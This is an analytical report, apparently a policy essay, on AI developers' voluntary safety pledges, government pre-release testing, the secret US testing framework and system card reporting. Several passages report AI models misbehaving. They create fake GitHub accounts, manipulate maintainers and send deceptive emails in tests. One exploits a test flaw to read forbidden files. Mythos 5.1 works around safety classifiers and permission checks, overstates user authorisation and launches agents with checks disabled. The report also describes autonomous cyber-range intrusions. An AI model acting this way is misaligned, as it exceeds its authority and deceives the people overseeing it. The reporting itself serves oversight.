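After testing, the centre shares its findings with the developer. NIST wrote that the agreements help drive "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to fix a flaw, delay the launch or go ahead anyway. NIST did not describe any power to block a release or any duty to publish. The company may mention the test in its system card, the government may issue a report, or neither may say anything publicly.

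### From Bletchley to the American agreements

In April 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that several leading developers had still not given the British institute early access to their models. The Bletchley statement contained no specific term that critics could hold the companies to, though the lack of access looked like a broken promise to anyone who had believed the publicity around the summit.

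The first American agreements were more definite. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed one with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Under the central term, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, each company would let the government test its "major new models" before and after release. That wording doesn't specify what makes a model "major", so a company might describe a substantial upgrade as minor and withhold it from testing. The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

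On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which meant it had agreements with five of the strongest American developers. The announcement didn't mention agreements with Meta or Amazon, which had both signed the White House pledges in July 2023. The government had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, though NIST didn't specify which terms had changed.

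NIST added that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. That is real activity, and more than the press had found in Britain two years earlier. But the evaluations were not necessarily published, and the total covers work both before and after release. Without a list of models and dates, nobody can work out which launches the centre missed. The evaluations could be split evenly among five developers, or one developer could account for most of them.

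The centre's published evaluations don't show whether American companies handed over their models early. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited two of them, from September 2025 and May 2026, as examples of the centre's public work. Both were of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The letter described DeepSeek's models as open-source, and testers can download such models without the developer's permission.

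### A published evaluation

The British institute, AISI, has published detailed results from testing a model before its release. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports on an exercise called Zero Energy.

Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. AISI built harder ranges after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model, in April 2026, to complete an easier one that imitated a small, weakly defended company. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders planted no weak route for the model to find, so a model could get in only through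 a weakness that the designers and reviewers had overlooked.

The institute ran three OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

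Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence, but it doesn't mean the model never fails. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. For GPT-6 Astra, the institute counted only the runs that finished, so its true rate could be lower.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In a real company, defenders would have had 15 hours in a typical run to notice the intruder. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states in the abstract that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards in place, as they are in public use.

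Between 10 and 13 November, the institute ran its tests on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and the test results appeared about two weeks after that. Customers who signed up in those two weeks did not have the government's findings, but they knew that OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cyber ability, the highest level in its safety framework, because the company announced the rating at launch.

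The institute, a government body, concluded that the results of its own test supported OpenAI's rating. Such a check would be more useful if a company had rated a model below the threshold and the testers disagreed. But OpenAI would have had little time to act on a disagreement, because the last test came only a few days before the launch.

The institute had published another evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in September. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, described how the model invented identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The tests involved no real systems. A supply-chain attack spreads through software that other programs depend on, so one compromised project can affect thousands of users.

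Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, counted 19 unauthorised actions in the institute's July tests, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models set up fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real projects, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. A government that asks for a model without safeguards therefore takes on some of the developer's responsibility for containing it. The institute has since been building new network controls and live monitoring.

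### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Until June 2026 the American arrangements depended on agreements with one small centre in the Commerce Department, CAISI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the leading roles to other agencies. Section 3 directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a testing scheme within 60 days. The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role and doesn't mention CAISI.

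The scheme starts with a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. Officials use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", in the White House's words, so a company may not learn exactly where the threshold is. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, called it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI.

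The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the company plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access

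The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to selected organisations, but press reports have often described them as a period before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, summarised the order as asking companies to share previews before models "are released to the public". If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government's access could begin on 1 September. On the common misreading, it would begin on 1 November, a month after the banks and power companies had the model.

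The difference matters most for a model that the public may never get. The order's wording covers a model like Mythos Preview, because its selected customers would be trusted partners, but the 2023 pledges did not clearly cover it. The wording fits less well when a company sells to everyone at once without releasing to partners first, because the 30 days then have no date to count back from. For some launches, the partner and public release dates nearly coincide. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model would go to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

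"Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a company that gives the government two days complies with the wording. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that an earlier draft had reportedly called for 90 days.

The threshold depends only on cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The 2023 pledge on testing listed biological, chemical and radiological risks first among its five areas. CAISI's agreements could still cover such a model because they deal with national security more broadly.

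The order expressly provides that nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked from a federal agency could not sue under the order, although other laws or a signed agreement might help.

The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

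Some observers doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray expected that review periods and a class of trusted partners could become requirements in practice. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. But the administration had already asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 and, according to the Congressional Research Service, had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Developers deciding whether to join the scheme would have known about both cases.

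### The framework nobody outside has read

The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that the White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline, but wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then reported that the administration had no plans to release it and would give details only to the companies taking part.

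The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies faced much the same problem with undefined terms in the 2023 White House text, but outsiders could read and debate those terms.

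The same sources told Axios that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and that nothing in it restricts such models once they are out. Excluding them after release is defensible because the government can download them like everyone else, but the case for excluding them before release is much weaker. A company that finds a serious danger in a closed model can still withdraw it or add safeguards. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't get them back, so only a test before release could prevent the harm. As Nolan pointed out, the exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, though Chinese developers were very unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review.

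Axios also learned that during the 30 days the government would keep models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that several administration officials would share the review instead of one agency. An inspector with access to the logs could later establish when a model arrived and who tested it. Nobody has suggested publishing even a summary of them.

Axios reported that employees "would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not make clear whose employees. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would go further than the 2023 pledges, which never asked a company to stop using its own model during testing. It would also burden a developer whose engineers rely on its newest model, since they would have to do without it for up to a month. If the phrase refers to government employees, the limit is an ordinary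 security precaution.

Officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to release as possible. This avoids testing an early version that differs from the one customers get, but it leaves less time to fix any problems found.

Accounts differ on whether the companies agreed to the framework. Nolan wrote on 6 August that the companies at the White House meeting, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, "agreed to the proposed arrangement". The official who spoke to Axios a few days earlier had confirmed only that the framework was complete, and had said that talks with industry about "next steps" were still under way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Both accounts could be true if the companies accepted the plan in principle at the meeting and left the details for later. Neither account mentions a signed document, and a company that simply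 didn't object in a staff-level meeting has promised very little.

On 10 September CBS News found that the White House had still not released the framework, and there has been no sign of publication since. Without the terms or a list of participants, the public cannot tell how many of the major American developers, if any, have kept to it since August.

### The dispute over British access

The framework's secrecy also left allied governments unsure whether they would count as trusted partners. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government didn't reply.

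On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly added that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

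A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported a more specific reason, that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. That concern is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws in government software, because each additional holder makes a leak more likely before engineers can repair the flaws. But it applies only until launch. After 22 September anyone could pay to use the new models, so a longer delay would have kept them from British testers but not from attackers.

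The administration soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without offending the White House. Within a month, the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model.

Holding the models back did not breach the Bletchley statement, but it showed that a third party's request could stop access. The White House needed no law or formal order, and British officials had no agreed term they could enforce against the companies. Readers of the institute's website would have noticed only that some reports were missing, and could not have known whether the reason was a refusal or a busy testing schedule.

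### The American testing centre

Britain was arguing for access when the Wall Street Journal reported, on 9 June 2026, that administration officials had directed CAISI, the American centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Trump's order into effect. Trump had signed the order a week earlier. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

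The pause was supposed to last while the government carried out the order. The framework was complete by August, but the centre did not resume publishing. That month, members of Congress began asking why. By 8 November the centre had still published nothing new, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The investigation described a weak organisation. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, although most of the companies whose models it tests are American. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

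Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had given a similar account in October, based on a story in The Information, of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

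Critics told the Associated Press that they feared political interference, and that officials might alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which is possible given how little it has now. But a tester's results are useful as a check only if people believe the tester would publish bad news, and the arrangement makes that harder to believe. Cairncross helped to stop the centre's reports in June, and in September his office made the request to keep models from the British institute. He would now also oversee some of the centre's senior staff. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but the centre no longer publishes its findings, so such evidence would be hard to get.

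### The argument over secrecy

The administration has serious reasons for keeping some results private. The order to stop publishing came as officials worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A report that describes how a model broke into a network could show attackers how to do the same. Publishing the benchmark would let developers train models on its questions, and publishing the threshold would let them aim just below it. Companies may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model without its safeguards if they trust the government to keep quiet about it.

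These arguments apply mainly to test questions, working attacks and exact thresholds, and are much weaker for the rules of the scheme. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Nolan quotes, called the framework "the rulebook for ensuring they don't endanger the public" and argued that it can't work if only technology companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and feared that it would be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. Smaller companies worried that customers would come to prefer models that appeared to have the government's approval.

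Some supporters of the administration's security aims also want more openness. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios in June that he agreed with the effort to protect critical infrastructure and valued the NSA's expertise. But he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and companies build on it.

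The British institute's practice suggests that a government can publish detailed test results. Its Zero Energy report gave success rates, times and costs for a model that OpenAI itself considered critically dangerous, along with the test conditions needed to interpret them. Checking a pledge would require even less information. If a government listed each model it received, with its arrival date, version and length of testing, anyone could compare the list with launch dates and see which models had been released untested. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the list. Developers could also publish the arrival dates themselves, unless the framework's nondisclosure terms, which only the participants know, prevent them.

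## Publishing test results for users

Outsiders can see whether a company has kept pledge 6, because a missing system card is obvious on launch day. Several times in 2025, journalists and researchers looked for one and found none. It takes much more work to decide whether the evidence in a card supports its conclusions.

### The wording of the pledge

In pledge 1, companies also promise to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures", which adds to what pledge 6 requires a report to contain. A card that lists scores without explaining how the company got them therefore falls short of the 2023 text. The preamble to the White House document describes making the results of safety assessments public as part of a company's duty, with no exceptions.

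Two phrases in the pledge make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. The first is "new significant model public releases". The pledge does not define "significant", which gives a company one more argument for not reporting. Yet it is hard to see how a release could be insignificant, because the July 2023 wording covers only models that outperform everything on the market.

The other phrase exempts dangerous-capability results that would not be "responsible to publicly disclose". It appears in brackets after the reference to safety evaluations, so the natural reading is that it doesn't cover performance limits or adversarial testing. On that reading, a company that found an easy way past its safeguards would still be committed to publishing that result, though probably not the method.

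### What a good card contains

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), a system card dated 1 September, is one of the longest examples, at more than 200 pages. It covers one model sold in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks many requests about biology and hacking, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The card includes results on weapons, automated AI research, cyberattacks, harmful requests, political bias, resistance to malicious instructions and the model's own conduct. Together, these cover everything on the pledge's list.

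It also includes unfavourable results, which gives readers some reason to believe the favourable ones. Anthropic reported that the model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors and that an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in a test environment to read files it shouldn't have reached. The company also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed over the summer.

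But the pledge is meant for users, and few will read 200 pages. Comparing different companies' cards is even harder. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed documentation for five leading models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They found 947 different section names, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different labels. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) proposed short standard summaries, partly because non-specialists find existing reports hard to use.

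The amount of detail also varies. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations over 16 pages in the card for Claude Opus 4. It rated Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It found no biological or chemical evaluations for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, but DeepSeek had not signed the pledges.

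### Standards for reporting a test

The most detailed standard for this part of a card is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. There are 28 criteria in six groups:

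- what threat the test relates to, and what score would count as worrying or reassuring
- how many questions it has, and how someone wrote and graded them
- which version of the model took it, with which safeguards and which elicitation methods
- how the model scored, with a margin of error
- how people scored on the same test, or why no human comparison was possible
- what the company concluded, what would have changed its mind and how long it had to consider the results before release

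A reviewer gives one point for each criterion a report meets and half a point for each one it partly meets. The information has to be in the report itself. If a company leaves out the human score because readers can find it in the paper that introduced the benchmark, it gets no credit.

Under STREAM, a company can also leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Pledge 6 requires no such outside check.

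*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded three reports from spring 2025 against the standard. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The table shows how many criteria the reports met at least partly.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
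| OpenAI, o3 | Questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, and the companies wrote them before the standard existed, so low scores don't show bad faith. But all three failed to meet the same seven criteria. No report included a sample question from a benchmark, a full account of elicitation or a statement of what evidence would have proved its conclusion wrong. Readers of Anthropic's report could not tell whether one private test of 33 questions on bioweapons required the model to recall simple facts or plan a difficult procedure.

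Leaving out a comparison can change what a reader concludes from test results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which made the results look like ordinary progress. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model outperformed the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

OpenAI's report on o3 had a different problem, which was that one test format may have been too easy to separate the model from the older o1. Both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, in which they must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

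STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a company could score full marks for a clear account of a poor test. Many of the tests have known weaknesses. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the biological evaluations in Anthropic's cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. Models soon reach the top of the scale on such tests, and the scores are then of little use for judging real danger.

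A reader of a single model card also can't tell which tests the company ran but left out. If a company runs eight tests, gets worrying results on two and publishes only the other six, every published figure is accurate but the overall impression is wrong. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting scheme, includes questions on whether the developer tested other versions without reporting the results. It also suggests cryptographic commitments. Before testing, a company would write its plan and threshold in a file, run the file through a program that turns it into a short code, and publish only the code. After the test, it would publish the file, and anyone could run the same program to confirm that the company hadn't changed the threshold. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) treats selective disclosure as a problem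 for any scheme in which companies report on themselves, and recommends outside audits and community testing to limit it.

### Checking one result from 2026

The same virology test appears in the card for Mythos 5.1, where the model scored 0.58. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the expert average of 0.221. The model appears to have done more than twice as well as specialists at solving practical problems in a virology laboratory, but readers need several more details to check that claim.

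| Detail | What the card gives |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Yes, 0.221 or above |
| Number of questions | Not in its account of the test, though the chart shows 95% confidence intervals |
| Question format | "Multiple-choice", without specifying one correct answer or several |
| Human baseline | The experts' average, but not how many took part or under what conditions |
| Model version | Unclear |
| Elicitation | The test now supports adjustable reasoning effort, but the account doesn't give the setting used |

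The fewer questions a test has, the more luck can affect the score. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 0.58 has a margin of about 0.06 with 300 questions and about 0.18 with 30. Either way, the model's score is well above 0.221. But its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 0.59, and that difference is too small to show which of the two is better.

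Anthropic's own figures show the same thing. It had recently rewritten the software for this test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 with the new one. The rewrite was enough to reverse their order, and Anthropic sensibly told readers not to attach meaning to differences of this size.

The question format could matter more. According to Reed and colleagues, the human scores for this test come from the harder format, in which questions have several correct answers. If Mythos 5.1 took the easier one, the comparison overstates its performance relative to humans. Anthropic refers readers to its earlier cards for a full description, so readers may be able to find out which format it used by checking them, but reports are marked down under STREAM for this practice.

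The hardest detail to determine is which version of the model Anthropic tested. On one page Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later it explains that the model tended to refuse questions in this group of tests, so several scores come from an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic may have meant "this section" narrowly, in which case the statements don't conflict, but the reader still can't tell which version scored 0.58. The Future of Life Institute noted in November 2025 that Anthropic had run its final biological tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, so the company has been clearer about this before.

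None of these gaps undermines Anthropic's conclusion, because the company treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons and applies the corresponding safeguards. Other companies have moved in the same direction. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how developers used to argue that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities, often on weak evidence, and then began to argue that their safeguards would prevent misuse. The most important pages of a card are now those on how well the safeguards work.

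Missing details matter much more when a company concludes that its model is *below* a threshold. Anthropic concludes this for novel weapons, where the threshold is the ability to replace one of a few world-leading specialists. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short but finds the evidence thin. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero out of four. With so few raters, replacing one could change the overall result.

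The reviewers also questioned a task in which models design RNA sequences. The human participants had two to three hours, and the model had a budget of a million tokens (fragments of text), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with a larger budget. They found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to check its chemical and biological conclusions before release, although METR had checked its conclusions on automated AI research. The reviewers could make these criticisms only because Anthropic had published the budget, the rubric and the individual ratings.

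### Late and missing reports in 2025

Four releases in 2025 led to public arguments about reporting.

| Release | Launch | Report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February | System card on 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Short card in mid-April, fuller report on 27 June | About three weeks, then 94 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | – |
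| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | Model card on 20 August | 42 days |

Deep Research is a tool that browses the web and writes long reports. OpenAI first offered it to subscribers paying $200 a month. It ran on an early version of o3, which was stronger than anything OpenAI had released, so pledge 6 arguably covered it. Outside researchers noticed that it had no system card because OpenAI had published one with o1 two months earlier. OpenAI published the card three weeks after launch, when it extended access to cheaper plans. It said it had finished its safety tests and internal reviews before the first launch, and disclosed that this was its first model to reach "medium" risk for cybersecurity. The pledge has no deadline, so the delay was not a clear breach, but the card came too late to help the first customers decide whether to use the tool.

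Google's case was harder to defend. It promoted Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and let the public use it from March, so the pledge applied on almost any reading. When TechCrunch, a technology news site, asked why there was no model card, Google's head of product for Gemini replied that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. The company said it had already tested the model for safety. But the pledge covers public releases and has no exception for experimental ones, and calling a model experimental doesn't change its risks.

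Google published a short card in mid-April, which several outside experts criticised as too sparse to show whether the company was keeping its commitments. The fuller version that Reed and colleagues graded came out on 27 June. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which also include public reporting. Google said it was honouring them.

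OpenAI said openly that it would not publish a system card for GPT-4.1, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI was probably right under the July 2023 wording, since GPT-4.1 was good at coding but other models on the market were stronger overall. The accusation that it broke its word was therefore weaker than in the other three cases. A month later OpenAI launched a web page of safety scores that included GPT-4.1. The page covered topics such as harmful content and false statements, but not weapons or cyberattacks. Many developers build products on models like this one, but the scope clause gives them no right to a report.

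xAI had not signed the White House pledges, so the complaint about Grok 4 rested on Seoul. xAI called Grok 4 the world's most intelligent model, which put it squarely within the Seoul definition of frontier AI. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly within about a week of the launch. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, responded that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but readers had no results to look at until the card appeared in August.

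Such delays had happened before. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card 87 days later. Between the launch and the card's publication, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in Transformer, cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o through internal testing in a week. Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC complained that even when companies claimed to have done thorough red-teaming, the public knew neither the results nor what the companies had tested for.

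In all four of the 2025 disputes, the gap came to light because someone looked for a document and found it missing. In three of them, the company published one within weeks. Public embarrassment was the only sanction, and it worked reasonably well for getting companies to publish cards but less well for improving what the cards contained.

### Corrections and pressure in 2026

Companies now revise cards after publication, so the launch-day version is an unreliable record. Anthropic published its card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. It removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview, and changed its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the group's latest report. Two days after releasing its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected mislabelled charts and the effort setting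 given for one result. The errors were small and typical of a very long document assembled in a hurry.

OpenAI's revisions were more substantial. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it clarified how some alignment tests related to the model's training and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". People who read the card in the first six days didn't have that important qualification. Both companies list their changes at the top, so returning readers can at least find them.

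David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October. He led transparency work on the company's safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In 3½ years at the company, he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He explained his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October, in the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), he objected to releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge, and wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

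OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It added that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. That same week, OpenAI had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed the company's own safety tests. This supports its claim that it holds models back.

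Robinson's complaint was about how much care OpenAI took between launches, which readers could not judge from a system card even if every figure in it were correct. Neither news report suggests that he accused OpenAI of publishing false results.

### The OECD questionnaire

The G7 code of conduct from October 2023 has its own reporting scheme, which opened in February 2025 and is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire, and the OECD puts their answers on a public website. The parts cover how companies identify risks; manage those risks and secure their systems; report on their models; govern themselves and handle incidents; label AI-generated content; fund safety research; and serve wider human interests.

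Twenty organisations answered in the first round, published in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Japanese technology and telecommunications companies and some much smaller organisations. Because they all answered the same questions, their answers are easier to compare than system cards.

The answers to the OECD questionnaire describe an organisation's general practices, not the test results for a particular model. A company can truthfully write that it red-teams its models before release without disclosing what the testers found in the latest one. The OECD does not audit the answers. An outsider can confirm that a company took part and can check its answers for contradictions with its other publications, but can't use the questionnaire to establish whether the practices exist.

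### Models in use before any report

A report published with a model's public release comes too late to inform anyone about the risks of the company's earlier internal use of the model. If the model is never released, pledge 6 doesn't require a report. So the pledge didn't require OpenAI to publish anything about the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, although the failure of such a strong model may matter more to the public than another successful launch.

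A model can also pose risks when its developer uses it internally. The September card for Mythos 5.1 reports what Anthropic found when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other AI agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish its tasks and had no goal of its own. The public learned of this behaviour only when the model went on sale.

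Some companies now report earlier than they have to. Before GPT-6 Astra went on sale, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described how the company had assessed the model's cyber abilities and explained the "Critical" threshold. A model crosses this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a single high-level instruction. OpenAI left the details of its safety, security and alignment tests for the system card. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment, including alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model.

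Anthropic's risk reports come closest to filling the gap because each covers all the company's models as of a given date. The August 2026 report covers them as of 15 July. If the next report appeared six months later, a model that staff began to use on 16 July could go without a full risk report for about seven months. By then a company may well be using a newer model to help build its successor.

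## Keeping model weights secure

Pledge 3, on weight security, also covers unreleased models, including those that only the company's own staff have used. Outsiders are less able to check this pledge than any of the others, partly because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail.

### What a thief gets

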